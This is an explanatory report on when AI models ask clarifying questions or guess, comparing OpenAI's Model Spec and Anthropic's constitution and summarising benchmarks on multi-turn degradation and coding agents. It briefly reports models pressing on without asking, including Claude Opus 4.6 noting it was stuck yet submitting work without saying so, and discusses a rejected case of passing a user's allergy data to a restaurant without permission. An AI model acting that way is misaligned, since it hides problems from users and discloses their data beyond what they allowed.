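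The rejected Giants reply is harder to fault on time alone. It names the team, so a football fan would see the mistake at once and could type "the NFL ones". Since that takes no longer than answering a question, guessing is better even if the guess has only a one-in-three chance of being right, for the same reason as in the Santa example. If the best guess has a 50% chance, asking is better only when a wrong guess takes up more than twice as much time as the question. That could happen if the model spends a minute searching or the user is listening to the names on a speaker. On a screen, a designer could reasonably disagree with OpenAI and let the model guess, with the team's name in the first line.

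OpenAI's title for the Giants example also allows a "comprehensive answer", meaning one that covers all the teams, though the example doesn't include one. Such an answer would list about eighty players for the two American teams alone. If the user had asked who coaches the Giants, the assistant should have given all three names, because they would have been quicker to read than a question.

The Valentine's card request differs from both because it has only one sensible reading but lacks the personal details the card needs. The model could write "your love is a guiding light", as the rejected reply does, but it can't guess how the couple met, and OpenAI comments that a completely generic card wouldn't really advance the conversation. The approved reply also asks whether the card should be romantic, funny or both, which is more doubtful. People often recognise the right tone only when they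 see it, as Kim and colleagues' test with crowdworkers suggests. Offering two opening lines in different tones and then asking for one shared memory would probably get more from the user than asking about tone, and the rule permits combining responses this way.

In the translation case, there may be nobody to answer a question. The instruction comes from a developer, and developers' programs often take the model's output directly and need it in a precise format. A question in place of code would break such a program. So the model picks Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and states that assumption in a comment, where it doesn't interfere with the code. An assumption in a comment would normally count as buried, but if this code is run in a browser, it will fail as soon as it tries to load the file system module, and the error will lead the developer to the comment.

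In the pill example, the request is clear, but the model lacks a fact that the user can read off the label in seconds. A guess might also lead someone to take the wrong medicine. The ease of answering and the serious harm both favour asking, so the example doesn't help with requests where one favours asking and the other favours guessing.

The same is true of most of the cases, so they work better as illustrations than as tests. Suppose someone asks for popular colleges in Springfield. Illinois, Massachusetts and Missouri each have a well-known Springfield, and none is as dominant as Rochester, New York, is among cities called Rochester. This case falls between the Rochester and Giants examples. Covering all three cities is the best reply because two or three colleges for each would fit in a few lines. It would not be the best reply if the user had asked for a detailed comparison of tuition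 and admissions.

### What changed in the 2026 versions

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. If someone with a broken leg asks for a cycling plan, for example, the assistant has to question whether they should be cycling, because asking which plan they prefer would not help.

OpenAI published a larger revision on 29 October. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now have to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The revision reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compares the old and new texts and considers them similar in philosophy and in practice. By his summary, a model given an ambiguous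 request should cover the possible readings if it can, ask for clarification as needed, or offer a safer alternative.

The new version rules out following instructions only literally. It also rules out a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so replaces the user's judgement with its own. For example, the model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat that prediction as the user's decision.

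Several new cases cover when remembered facts can replace a question. If a user has discussed a group of three restaurants in earlier conversations and now wants a marketing plan, the model should use the restaurants' names without asking which business the user means, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. When it helps someone compare job offers, it may rely on a priority they mentioned before, such as predictable hours. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) notes that the model has to make such assumptions visible and let the user correct them. The user will see those names in the marketing plan, but a preference for predictable hours could affect the job comparison without appearing in it, so the model has to state that assumption.

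In another case, quoted by thezvi, a user tells the model to find and order a chicken pad thai for under $20. The model can see an old order confirmation that mentions a severe peanut allergy. In the reply OpenAI approves, the model finds a restaurant, mentions the earlier note and asks whether to add an allergy note to this order. OpenAI rejects placing the order without checking first, and it also rejects adding the note without asking and then telling the user that the food will come without peanuts.

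That last reply states an assumption, and probably a correct one. But the user told one restaurant about the allergy, and the model would be passing that medical information to another without permission. Stating an assumption lets the user fix a mistake only if they see it before anything irreversible happens, and a disclosure can't be undone. thezvi finds the example odd because pad thai normally contains crushed peanuts, and a person with a severe allergy would hardly order it from just any restaurant. His objection is fair, but the odd order could also be a reason to suspect that the note is out of date or belongs to somebody else in the household, which only the user can confirm.

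A similar approach applies to standing instructions. If a user has told the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and then asks for a chocolate lava cake, the model should ask one simple question, then order the cake if they confirm the exception. If the same user asks for cupcakes for their child's class, Clubic reports that the model should order them without asking, presumably because that isn't an impulse purchase. To tell these cases apart, the model has to work out why the user gave the instruction.

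thezvi's main complaint about the new examples is that many have "overdetermined answers", with several reasons all pointing the same way, and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The lava cake and the cupcakes escape some of this criticism, since they show where one rule stops applying. A single example seldom does. Anyone who writes a policy of this kind would do well to write its cases in pairs that differ in one detail, as the Giants case does with and without memory.

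None of these documents is evidence of what ChatGPT does. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of the guidelines.

### How Claude's constitution compares

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. A user who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want new arguments, so rewriting the content would be too liberal. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation and ask for clarification when the request is genuinely ambiguous.

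Both companies warn against a model taking requests too literally or deciding for itself what the user "really" wants. They also expect the model to take unstated standards into account. Anthropic's example is that a programmer usually doesn't want the assistant to switch programming languages, even if they never said so. For a simple request like the one about Rochester, the two documents lead to the same answer, because New York is the most plausible interpretation.

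OpenAI's guidance leaves less open than Anthropic's. OpenAI gives an order of work, a list of permitted responses, a default for close calls and cases marked right or wrong. Anthropic gives an aim and a few examples, and leaves Claude to judge when ambiguity is "genuine". In the Valentine's card example, the request isn't ambiguous in the ordinary sense, and its most plausible interpretation is that the user wants a card. OpenAI specifies how to respond, whereas Anthropic's constitution would allow Claude to write the card, ask about the husband or do some of each.

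A procedure makes behaviour more predictable, which is OpenAI's stated reason for having defaults. It is also easier to audit. A tester can turn the Rochester case into a hundred similar requests and count how often the model asks, whereas testers applying a general aim may disagree about whether an ambiguity was genuine. But a model may learn superficial patterns from the cases, such as guessing about cities and asking about sports teams. A general aim gives it fewer patterns to copy and may work better for requests nobody foresaw.

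thezvi describes OpenAI's text as rules of action and Anthropic's as an emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. On unclear requests, though, the two still differ only in degree, because OpenAI's rule already depends on judgement at every important step and the revision requires more of it. Neither company has published a comparison that shows whether rules or aims get a model to ask at the right times. Both documents treat autonomous work separately, since stopping to ask has different consequences there.

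### Attempting first or asking first

The main argument for attempting first is that only users who meant something less likely have to do extra work. If discarding a wrong attempt takes less time than answering a question, then by the rule in the previous section asking can't be worthwhile, however unsure the assistant is. Many chat replies meet that condition because the user can see within seconds that the answer is about the wrong thing. An attempt also gives people who haven't formed a preference something to react to, and it can reveal a gap that neither the user nor the assistant had thought of.

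But attempting an answer first depends on users noticing what is wrong and being able to fix it. In the Claude conversations that Shao and colleagues studied, more than a third of users' attempts to supply missing information or correct a misunderstanding were unproductive. A polished answer may also hide a choice the assistant made. In the phone comparison, for example, weighting price and camera differently might have reversed the verdict.

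Asking first makes most sense when an answer is slow to produce or slow to check. Suppose a research agent takes 20 minutes to write a report and the user takes another 10 to see that it addresses the wrong question. A wrong guess wastes 30 minutes, so a question that takes 1.5 minutes is worth asking whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 5%. The same question is never worth asking for an answer that the user can dismiss in 30 seconds, because the question takes longer than dismissing the answer.

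| Task | Better start | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A short factual question with one likely reading | Attempt, naming the reading | A wrong answer is quick to spot and correct |
| A slogan, a colour scheme or the tone of a letter | Attempt, with two contrasting options | Users recognise what they want more easily than they describe it |
| A small change to code that has good tests | Attempt | Tests catch many mistakes, and the change is easy to undo |
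| A complaint to a landlord | Ask for the dates and facts | Only the user has them, and an invented date could do harm |
| A long report or a large program | Ask about the purpose | A wrong attempt takes long to produce and to check |
| A payment, or a message to another person | Prepare it, then confirm any doubtful detail | The assistant may not be able to reverse it |

An assistant can also ask too early, before it has looked at enough to know which details matter. If only one restaurant in town has a table on Friday, asking about cuisine is pointless, and the assistant may need to ask whether Saturday would do instead. OpenAI lets the model ask after it has gathered information and sketched some possible plans. For many tasks, doing the work that is the same under every reading and asking where the readings diverge is better than asking at the start or not asking at all.

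Attempting first by default has a further risk. Models already attempt too readily, as the tests on the simulated iPhone showed, so a model told to "attempt unless the harm is too high" may carry on as before. Whoever adopts the default should therefore add a short list of details that the assistant must never guess, such as allergies, recipients and amounts of money. For those, the assistant should use what the user has clearly told it for this task, or ask.

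## Wording the questions and limiting their number

When only the user can supply a detail, the wording of the question affects how long it takes to answer and whether the answer is useful. The number of questions also matters, partly because language models do worse on a task when they receive its details a few at a time.

### Questions the user can answer

"Can you provide more details?" leaves the user to work out what is missing, which users can rarely do. A question can also be too technical. *Asking What Matters* gives the example of a user who reports a software bug and is asked about the internal state of the cache manager. The answer might help, but most users have no way of finding it.

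The same paper compared questions that GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano asked about 500 incomplete bug reports. A question counted as answerable if the full report contained the answer, though the full report is only a rough guide to what a real user knows. Answerable questions tended to be about things the user could observe, such as the URL in an error message. One example of an unanswerable question was which internal error-handling logic had failed.

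Some details help more than others. Removing information from bug reports cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages had the strongest link with success, ahead of descriptions of what the program should have done, though the estimates overlapped too much to be sure of the order. "What error message do you see?" is therefore a good first question about a bug. The user can copy the text, which may point the agent to the faulty file.

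Even a specific question can be too long. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) includes a model conversation in which a user asks where the City-County Building is. The assistant asks which city, the user replies "Salt Lake City", and the assistant answers. The accompanying instructions discourage both asking again and listing every possible meaning before the question. Someone who knows the city can type its name faster than they can read a list of candidates.

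### Offered choices and open questions

Offering choices saves typing and shows the user what kind of answer would help. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) tested this with software that writes small programs from examples. When several programs fitted the examples, the software asked the user either to answer a multiple-choice question or to supply the correct output for a new input. People answered the multiple-choice questions 38% more accurately and slightly faster. Some of that advantage probably came from not having to type out tables, and the comparison doesn't show whether choices work better than an open question in ordinary words.

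The main risk of offering a list of answers is that the right one isn't on it. A user who wants a private room but sees only "indoors" and "terrace" may click "indoors" and get a table in the middle of a noisy restaurant. The assistant then treats the wrong answer as the user's preference. A text box or a "not sure" option reduces this risk. For names, dates and amounts, the assistant usually can't list the likely answers, so an open question is better.

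Claude Code has a tool for asking multiple-choice questions. According to Anthropic's documentation, each use can present one to four questions with two to four options each. The tool can let users pick several options and show previews where a picture helps, as with page layouts. Anthropic tells developers who build on the tool to add an "Other" choice with a text box, because the options won't always cover what users want. Claude asks these questions especially often in plan mode, where it reads the existing code and clarifies what the user wants before proposing a plan.

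In the third design Anthropic tried, described in its *Seeing like an agent*, questions appear in a pop-up and the agent stops until the user answers. This makes questions hard to miss but delays the work if the user is away.

### Ranking the open points and stopping

With several details still open, an assistant can choose its questions like this:

1. List the open points. Drop any that the context settles and any that the user couldn't answer.
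2. Imagine two plausible answers to each remaining point, and work out how the result would differ. Drop the point if it wouldn't.
3. Rank the rest by value of information.
4. Ask about the top one to three in a single message, and state assumptions for the others.
5. After the reply, check the remaining points again. Stop when no further answer would change the result enough to be worth the user's time.

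In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated most of this for programming. Their method collects many candidate questions, then removes those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume another. The method runs all six on the same set of at least seven inputs. It keeps the question only if, on at least one input, two or more programs in each group agree on an output and the two groups' outputs differ. Requiring agreement within each group makes it less likely that a bug in one program will be mistaken for a real difference.

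Fang and colleagues tested this on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, with at most five questions per task. Each incomplete task came with a list of the questions a good assistant should ask. The table gives averages over four models.

| Method | Share of its questions that were on the list | Share of the list that it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides for itself | 42% | 19% |
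| Second agent reviews the decision (Ask-or-Assume) | 33% | 24% |
| Asks when sample programs disagree (ClarifyGPT) | 17% | 28% |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% |

More than half of CONTRA's questions were still not on the benchmark's list. Some of them may have been reasonable questions that the benchmark's designers hadn't thought of. The scores also don't show whether the finished programs were better.

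The recheck after each answer made the largest difference. When Fang and colleagues removed it from the version that used GPT-5-mini, the share of its questions that were on the list fell from 36% to 21%, while the share of the list it covered rose by only two percentage points. Most of the extra questions therefore added nothing from the list. Without the test with six programs, the method asked more unnecessary questions but also more of the necessary ones, so the test sometimes filters out a question that matters.

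Generating a varied set of candidates helps with the first step. *CLAIM* (2026) labels each candidate question by the kind of information requested and keeps later candidates from overlapping with earlier ones. It then picks the question that would remove the most uncertainty, which can still be one whose answer changes nothing, like the one about whether the parents are driving.

### A poor set of questions, rewritten

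Suppose a user types "write an email telling our customers that prices are going up". An assistant might respond with these seven questions.

| Question | Problem | Better approach |
|---|---|---|
| "Can you tell me more about the increase?" | The user has to work out what the email needs | Ask for the prices and the start date |
| "Who is the audience?" | The request already says customers | Ask which customers will pay the new price |
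| "What tone would you like?" | Hard to answer before seeing a draft | Use a plain, friendly tone and say so |
| "How long should it be?" | The user can easily have it shortened | Keep it short and say so |
| "Should it explain the reasons?" | The email works without them | Leave them out and say so |
| "How many customers do you expect to lose?" | The answer wouldn't change the email | Drop it |
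| "Would you like a social media post too?" | It concerns a different task | Drop it |

The rewritten message has two questions:

> What are the old and new prices, and when does the change start? Who will pay the new price: everyone from that date, existing customers from their next renewal, new customers only, or some other group? I'll keep the email short and friendly, and I won't give a reason for the increase unless you send me one.

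The first question is open because only the user has the figures. The second offers choices because there are only a few common arrangements, and guessing wrong could mean promising thousands of customers a price they won't get. If the user replies "new customers only", the email should instead reassure existing customers. Answers to further questions wouldn't change the email much, so the assistant should start writing.

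### One message or several rounds

When an assistant has several questions, asking them in one message saves the user from waiting and coming back for each one. In the dinner example, which uses made-up numbers, answering a question takes 0.5 minutes and each interruption adds 1.5 minutes for waiting and lost patience, so two questions take 2.5 minutes in one message and 4 minutes in two.

If the assistant asks both questions at once, the first answer may make the second question pointless. If the second is necessary with probability *r*, asking one at a time takes 2 + 2*r* minutes on average, compared with 2.5 minutes for asking both at once. With these figures, the assistant should ask both at once unless *r* is below 25%. CONTRA asks one question at a time, but its test doesn't include the time a person would spend waiting between questions.

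Extra rounds can also make the model's own work worse. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user later adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will say three hours instead of the correct five.

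Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores averaged 39% lower when the model received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when it received the whole instruction at once. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models that got all the pieces as a list in one message did almost as well as with the original instruction. The models' consistency suffered more than their best work, with the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubling.

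In a smaller test with 31 complex instructions, splitting each instruction into two pieces was enough to cause most of the drop in performance. The drop may not occur in tasks made of separate parts. Two models translated a document about as well when given a few sentences at a time as when given the whole text.

Newer models still have the problem, though several do better:

- The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The average drop was 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.
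- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, used the four tasks that have a clear right answer and revealed the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2 fell from more than 90% to 48.5%.
- Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran all six tasks on five models. The drop ranged from 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22 for the small model Qwen3-14B, with GPT-4o at 19.

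Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training can't close the gap on their own, because the user's messages leave out what the model needs. Smaller drops on some newer models suggest that training can narrow it, though. The problem also occurs outside Laban's tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found it in questions that require several facts, even when the model could search for them. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models wrote programs while the requirements grew over eight turns, and in 40% to 73% of tasks the program lost behaviour that had once been correct.

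These results don't show that an assistant should guess instead of asking. Laban's simulated user revealed the next piece of the request whether or not the model had asked for it, and the baseline was a complete request, which an assistant facing a gap doesn't have. If anything, the results favour asking before drafting. On the code and arithmetic tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so the tasks they answered early may have differed in other ways. But Laban and colleagues also found that answers grew longer with each attempt, which suggests the models kept building on earlier wrong guesses.

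The case for attempting a task before asking questions is weaker when each new detail changes the whole solution, as in a database query, because a draft can then be a poor starting point.

After the user answers, the assistant can reduce the damage by writing out the complete request and working from that. Laban and colleagues tried several ways of repeating the details on four of the tasks.

| How the details arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
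|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, all at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier ones each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The model gets the same list in the second and last rows, but in the last row the old conversation, including its wrong answers, comes first. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower that way. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation. A product could do this for them. Liu and colleagues had a second model rewrite the conversation as one full request before the assistant answered, which raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% to 72.6%. Merely telling the model to expect an incomplete request over several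 turns raised scores by about 1%.

Deleting the assistant's earlier replies is less dependable. Li and colleagues replaced them with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right answer, this fixed 51% of the failures but turned 15% of the successes into failures, and results on code got worse overall. Some earlier replies evidently contain work that the final answer depends on.

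### Limits in the makers' prompting guides

OpenAI's advice on questions for developers who write instructions for its models depends on the product. Under a sample instruction in its GPT-5.2 guide (OpenAI, 2025), a model that receives an ambiguous request should either ask up to three precise questions or present two or three plausible interpretations with clearly labelled assumptions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* has a much stricter sample prompt for developers who want an agent to work with fewer interruptions. It tells the model never to stop or hand back when it is uncertain, but to "research or deduce the most reasonable approach and continue", and not to ask the user to confirm or clarify assumptions. That may suit an agent working on a copy of some code, where a person reviews every change. But it would stop a food-ordering assistant from asking about shellfish, so a developer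 who copies the prompt should add a list of details the model must never guess.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* leaves more of the choice to developers. For customer-facing products, it recommends defining a "collaboration style", which includes when the model asks questions and when it makes assumptions.

A limit of three questions is a sensible default, but OpenAI's advice includes no evidence that three is better than two or four. If one answer would be enough, the assistant should ask only that question. It should exceed the limit if a fourth question concerns an irreversible payment.

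### Closing offers are a separate problem

Many complaints about chatbots that ask too much are about the questions and offers they add after answering. TechRadar's *I got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* compares ChatGPT to an over-eager intern because it kept ending replies with suggestions such as putting the information in a table. In *Model keeps asking "Is there anything else I can help you with?"*, a post on Google's developer forum, Hernando reported that the company's model ended almost every reply with that question, even in voice mode.

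A rule such as "ask no more than one question per reply" treats necessary questions and optional offers alike, since both may end in a question mark. Suppose an assistant is asked to write an email about a new price. It may need to ask who will pay that price, and it may also offer to write a social media post. The user can ignore the offer and still have a complete answer, but the assistant can't write a correct email until it knows who will pay. It could obey the rule by dropping the question about the price and keeping the offer.

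The rule also misses offers that aren't phrased as questions. In TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*, the writer asks ChatGPT what a heart valve replacement is. After a full explanation, ChatGPT adds "If you want, I can also explain" and lists four more topics, including famous people who have had valve surgery.

Instead of capping the number of questions, a developer can tell the model to ask only those whose answers would change the current result, and to end its reply when the request is complete. Banning phrases such as "Would you like me to" would be too crude, because an assistant that has drafted an email may need those words to ask whether to send it.

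## Deciding when to ask during a long task

An agent that works on one request for minutes or hours has to decide when to ask a question as well as whether to ask it. Later steps build on earlier ones, so a wrong guess spoils more work the longer it stands. If the user has left, a question stops the work until they come back. Some steps, such as emailing a list of customers, cannot be undone.

Suppose an agent has an hour of work left and is 80% sure of a detail that affects all of it. If the user can answer in a minute or two, the agent should ask. If the user has just gone into an hour-long meeting, waiting delays the result by an hour. Carrying on has a 20% chance of causing up to an hour of rework, which is an average delay of at most 12 minutes, so the agent should post the question where the user will see it and keep working. This calculation doesn't apply if the next step is irreversible,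 because rework can't undo it.

### How much a late answer is worth

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of a missing fact changes as an agent gets on with a task. They used 84 incomplete requests from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has short jobs with software tools, TheAgentCompany has office work on a simulated company's systems, and SWE-Bench Pro has repairs to real software. For each request and model, the experiment went like this:

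1. The agent received the full request. The average number of actions it took set the length of the task.
2. The agent received the incomplete request and never learned the missing fact.
3. The agent received the incomplete request, and a message from the user supplied the fact after 10% of that number of actions. In other runs the message came after 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.
4. The agent made three attempts under each condition. The score was the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

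A typical message was "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents had no way to ask for this information, so their skill at asking couldn't affect the scores. The experiment included more than 6,000 runs with four models, one of which did only the MCP-Atlas tasks.

Gulati and colleagues sorted the missing facts into goals (what to deliver), inputs (where the data is), constraints (rules the result must satisfy) and context. The table gives the success rate for the tasks where timing had a visible effect.

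| Missing fact | Full request | After 10% | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, tool tasks | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, software repair | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, software repair | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Constraint, software repair | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

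On the tool tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the work raised success by 38 points. The gain fell to 10 points after 30% and to nothing after 70%. Learning the input had a smaller effect that faded more slowly. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an agent can still use a missing input if it learns it by about halfway through. The results on software repairs support this, with a gain of 16 points at halfway, but the gain on the tool tasks at that point was only 3 points, or about one case.

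The other results are weak evidence. On tool tasks where the request lacked a constraint, agents did no better when given the full request. The office tasks were so hard that agents succeeded in at most 29% of cases even with the full request, and very few requests lacked context. Each row of the table also covers only 18 to 31 cases, which is probably why some software repairs went better with a late message than with the full request.

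*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* also reports that getting an answer after the midpoint of a task leaves the agent worse off than getting none. The evidence for this is weak, since the clearest example, the fall from 33% to 25% for inputs on the tool tasks, is a difference of about two cases. In software repair, receiving a goal, input or constraint after 90% of the work was done still raised success by 12 to 25 points. An agent that discovers late that it is missing information should therefore still ask, at least when it can revise its work.

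Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple model. Let *C* be the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing fact. Learning the fact is then worth at most its value at the start multiplied by 1 − *C*. If learning it at the start would have saved 20 minutes and 60% of the actions so far depend on it, learning it now can save at most 8 minutes.

One of their tasks was to export data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis". The user wanted CSV, but all three AI models chose JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. When the correction came after 10% of the work, they used the right format from the start. When it came halfway through, two of the three had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all of them had finished in the wrong format. In another task, the user didn't say which table held the customer records. The agents eventually found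 it by searching the database, so they needed the user's answer less. In their model, an agent can't undo what it has done. This is truer of sending an email than of editing code, which may be why late answers remained useful in software repair.

### When agents ask unprompted

In a second experiment, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions at any point. Each model did 100 sessions of office tasks and was told that critical information might be missing and to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the missing information was the task's goal, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually asked too late to get the most from the answer.

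GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as often as Claude but completed 3% of its tasks, while Claude completed 11%. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of questions matters more than their number, though they call this a hypothesis. Their examples don't support it well, because GPT-5.2 tended to ask specific questions, such as whether to use fiscal or calendar quarter data, while Claude asked broader ones about output format. A simpler explanation is that the models differ in how well they do office work, and asking can't help an agent that would fail even with the answer. Researchers have to compare the same model with and without the ability to ask questions to measure how much asking helps.

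### What coding agents gain from asking

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with 500 reports of real software faults. GPT-4o shortened each report to a general description of the problem, without the details needed to fix it. Coding agents then worked from the full report, from the short version alone, or from the short version with a simulated user who had the full report and could answer questions. Asking raised the number of faults fixed by up to 74% over the short version alone. When they could ask, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 89% as many faults as it did with the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B, the weakest model, fixed 54% as many.

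The agents asked because their instructions required it. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues made asking optional, most models either seldom asked or asked about full and short reports alike. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly the instructions encouraged it. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which, with the strongest encouragement, asked questions on 82% of the short reports and only 3% of the full ones. However, reports this short are easier to recognise as incomplete than most requests that lack information.

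*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer test with larger projects, also compared asking at different times. Its 100 tasks came from software jobs on the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent started with an incomplete request and could question a simulated client. In the standard version, it had to finish its questions before it wrote any code. In another version, it could alternate between asking and coding. The table shows the percentage of projects that passed every test.

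| Model | No questions | Questions at any time | Questions before coding | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 26 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 13 | 39 | 71 |

Both models did much better when they asked first, even though the other version also allowed them to ask first. Li and colleagues suggest that agents that learn the requirements while coding confuse their old assumptions with the client's answers. Agents that had asked during coding also gave worse answers when questioned about the requirements afterwards, which fits this explanation.

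*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a simulated user who gave a vague instruction, inspected the agent's work and revealed further requirements one at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51% of the tasks when it had every requirement at the start and 27% when it got them this way, and GPT-5.5 fell from 48% to 25%. A model then labeled the causes of 287 failures. About a third of the labels were for a requirement that the user had stated earlier and the agent never carried out, while 14% were for a misunderstanding or a bad assumption. An agent on a long task should therefore keep a written list of requirements, update it after every answer and check the finished work against it.

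An agent can't ask everything at the start because it hasn't yet found all the gaps. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators put three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description and a way to ask questions. For example, an agent that has to count "quick pit stops" in motor racing may expect the database to define "quick", and has to look there to learn that it doesn't.

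Even with full access, the agents completed only 4% to 24% of tasks when they had to judge when to ask, compared with 75% to 89% when they had all the information. The first range is so low partly because a single unresolved gap was enough to fail a task. OpenAI's models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work without asking.

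An agent can explore the files before it asks questions and still ask them before it starts coding. In SWE-Clar, the agents could read the client's files before and between their questions. Exploring first also leaves an agent with fewer questions to ask. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 4 read the code before it asked, and got about as much information from four questions per task as Qwen 3 Coder got from six.

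Agents also tend to stop asking too soon. When the agents in SWE-Clar started coding, they had fully learned only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request. An agent could miss fewer requirements by writing a plan after the first answers and checking it for steps that still depend on a guess.

### How often Claude Code asks

All these tests used simulated users. The best evidence on real users comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which includes an analysis of about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds, so many users were probably still watching when it ended. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns took more than 45 minutes, long enough that the user could have left.

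Anthropic had Claude sort the tasks by complexity. Both Claude's questions and people's interruptions became more common as tasks got harder, but questions increased faster. Anthropic reports that Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a summary of the findings by the software company Cosmic.

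The next table gives the most common reasons why Claude stopped working and why people interrupted it. Claude identified these reasons too.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
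| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were clearly to clarify the request. Some of the choices between approaches must also have depended on what the user wanted, but others may have been technical decisions that Claude could have made alone. People most often interrupted to supply missing context, which suggests that Claude may also have failed to ask questions it should have asked.

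The frequency of Claude's questions doesn't show that users needed them. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessarily, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it asks. A complex task also gives an agent more chances to stop and ask, so even a model with poor judgement might ask more on hard tasks than on easy ones.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each action in advance, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also have had harder tasks. An experienced user who is watching may therefore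 prefer a visible log of the agent's assumptions to a series of questions.

In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. As a rough guide, then, a question about what the program should do concerns a decision most users expect to make, while a question about how to organise the code usually doesn't.

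### What OpenAI and Anthropic require of autonomous agents

OpenAI expects an agent to fill in details by itself while carefully controlling its side effects in the real world. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI allows highly autonomous work only within a scope that the user and the model both understand. The scope covers three things:

- the smaller goals that the model may pursue on the way
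- the side effects that the user accepts, such as spending money, changing files or disclosing data
- the points at which the model must pause for an answer or approval.

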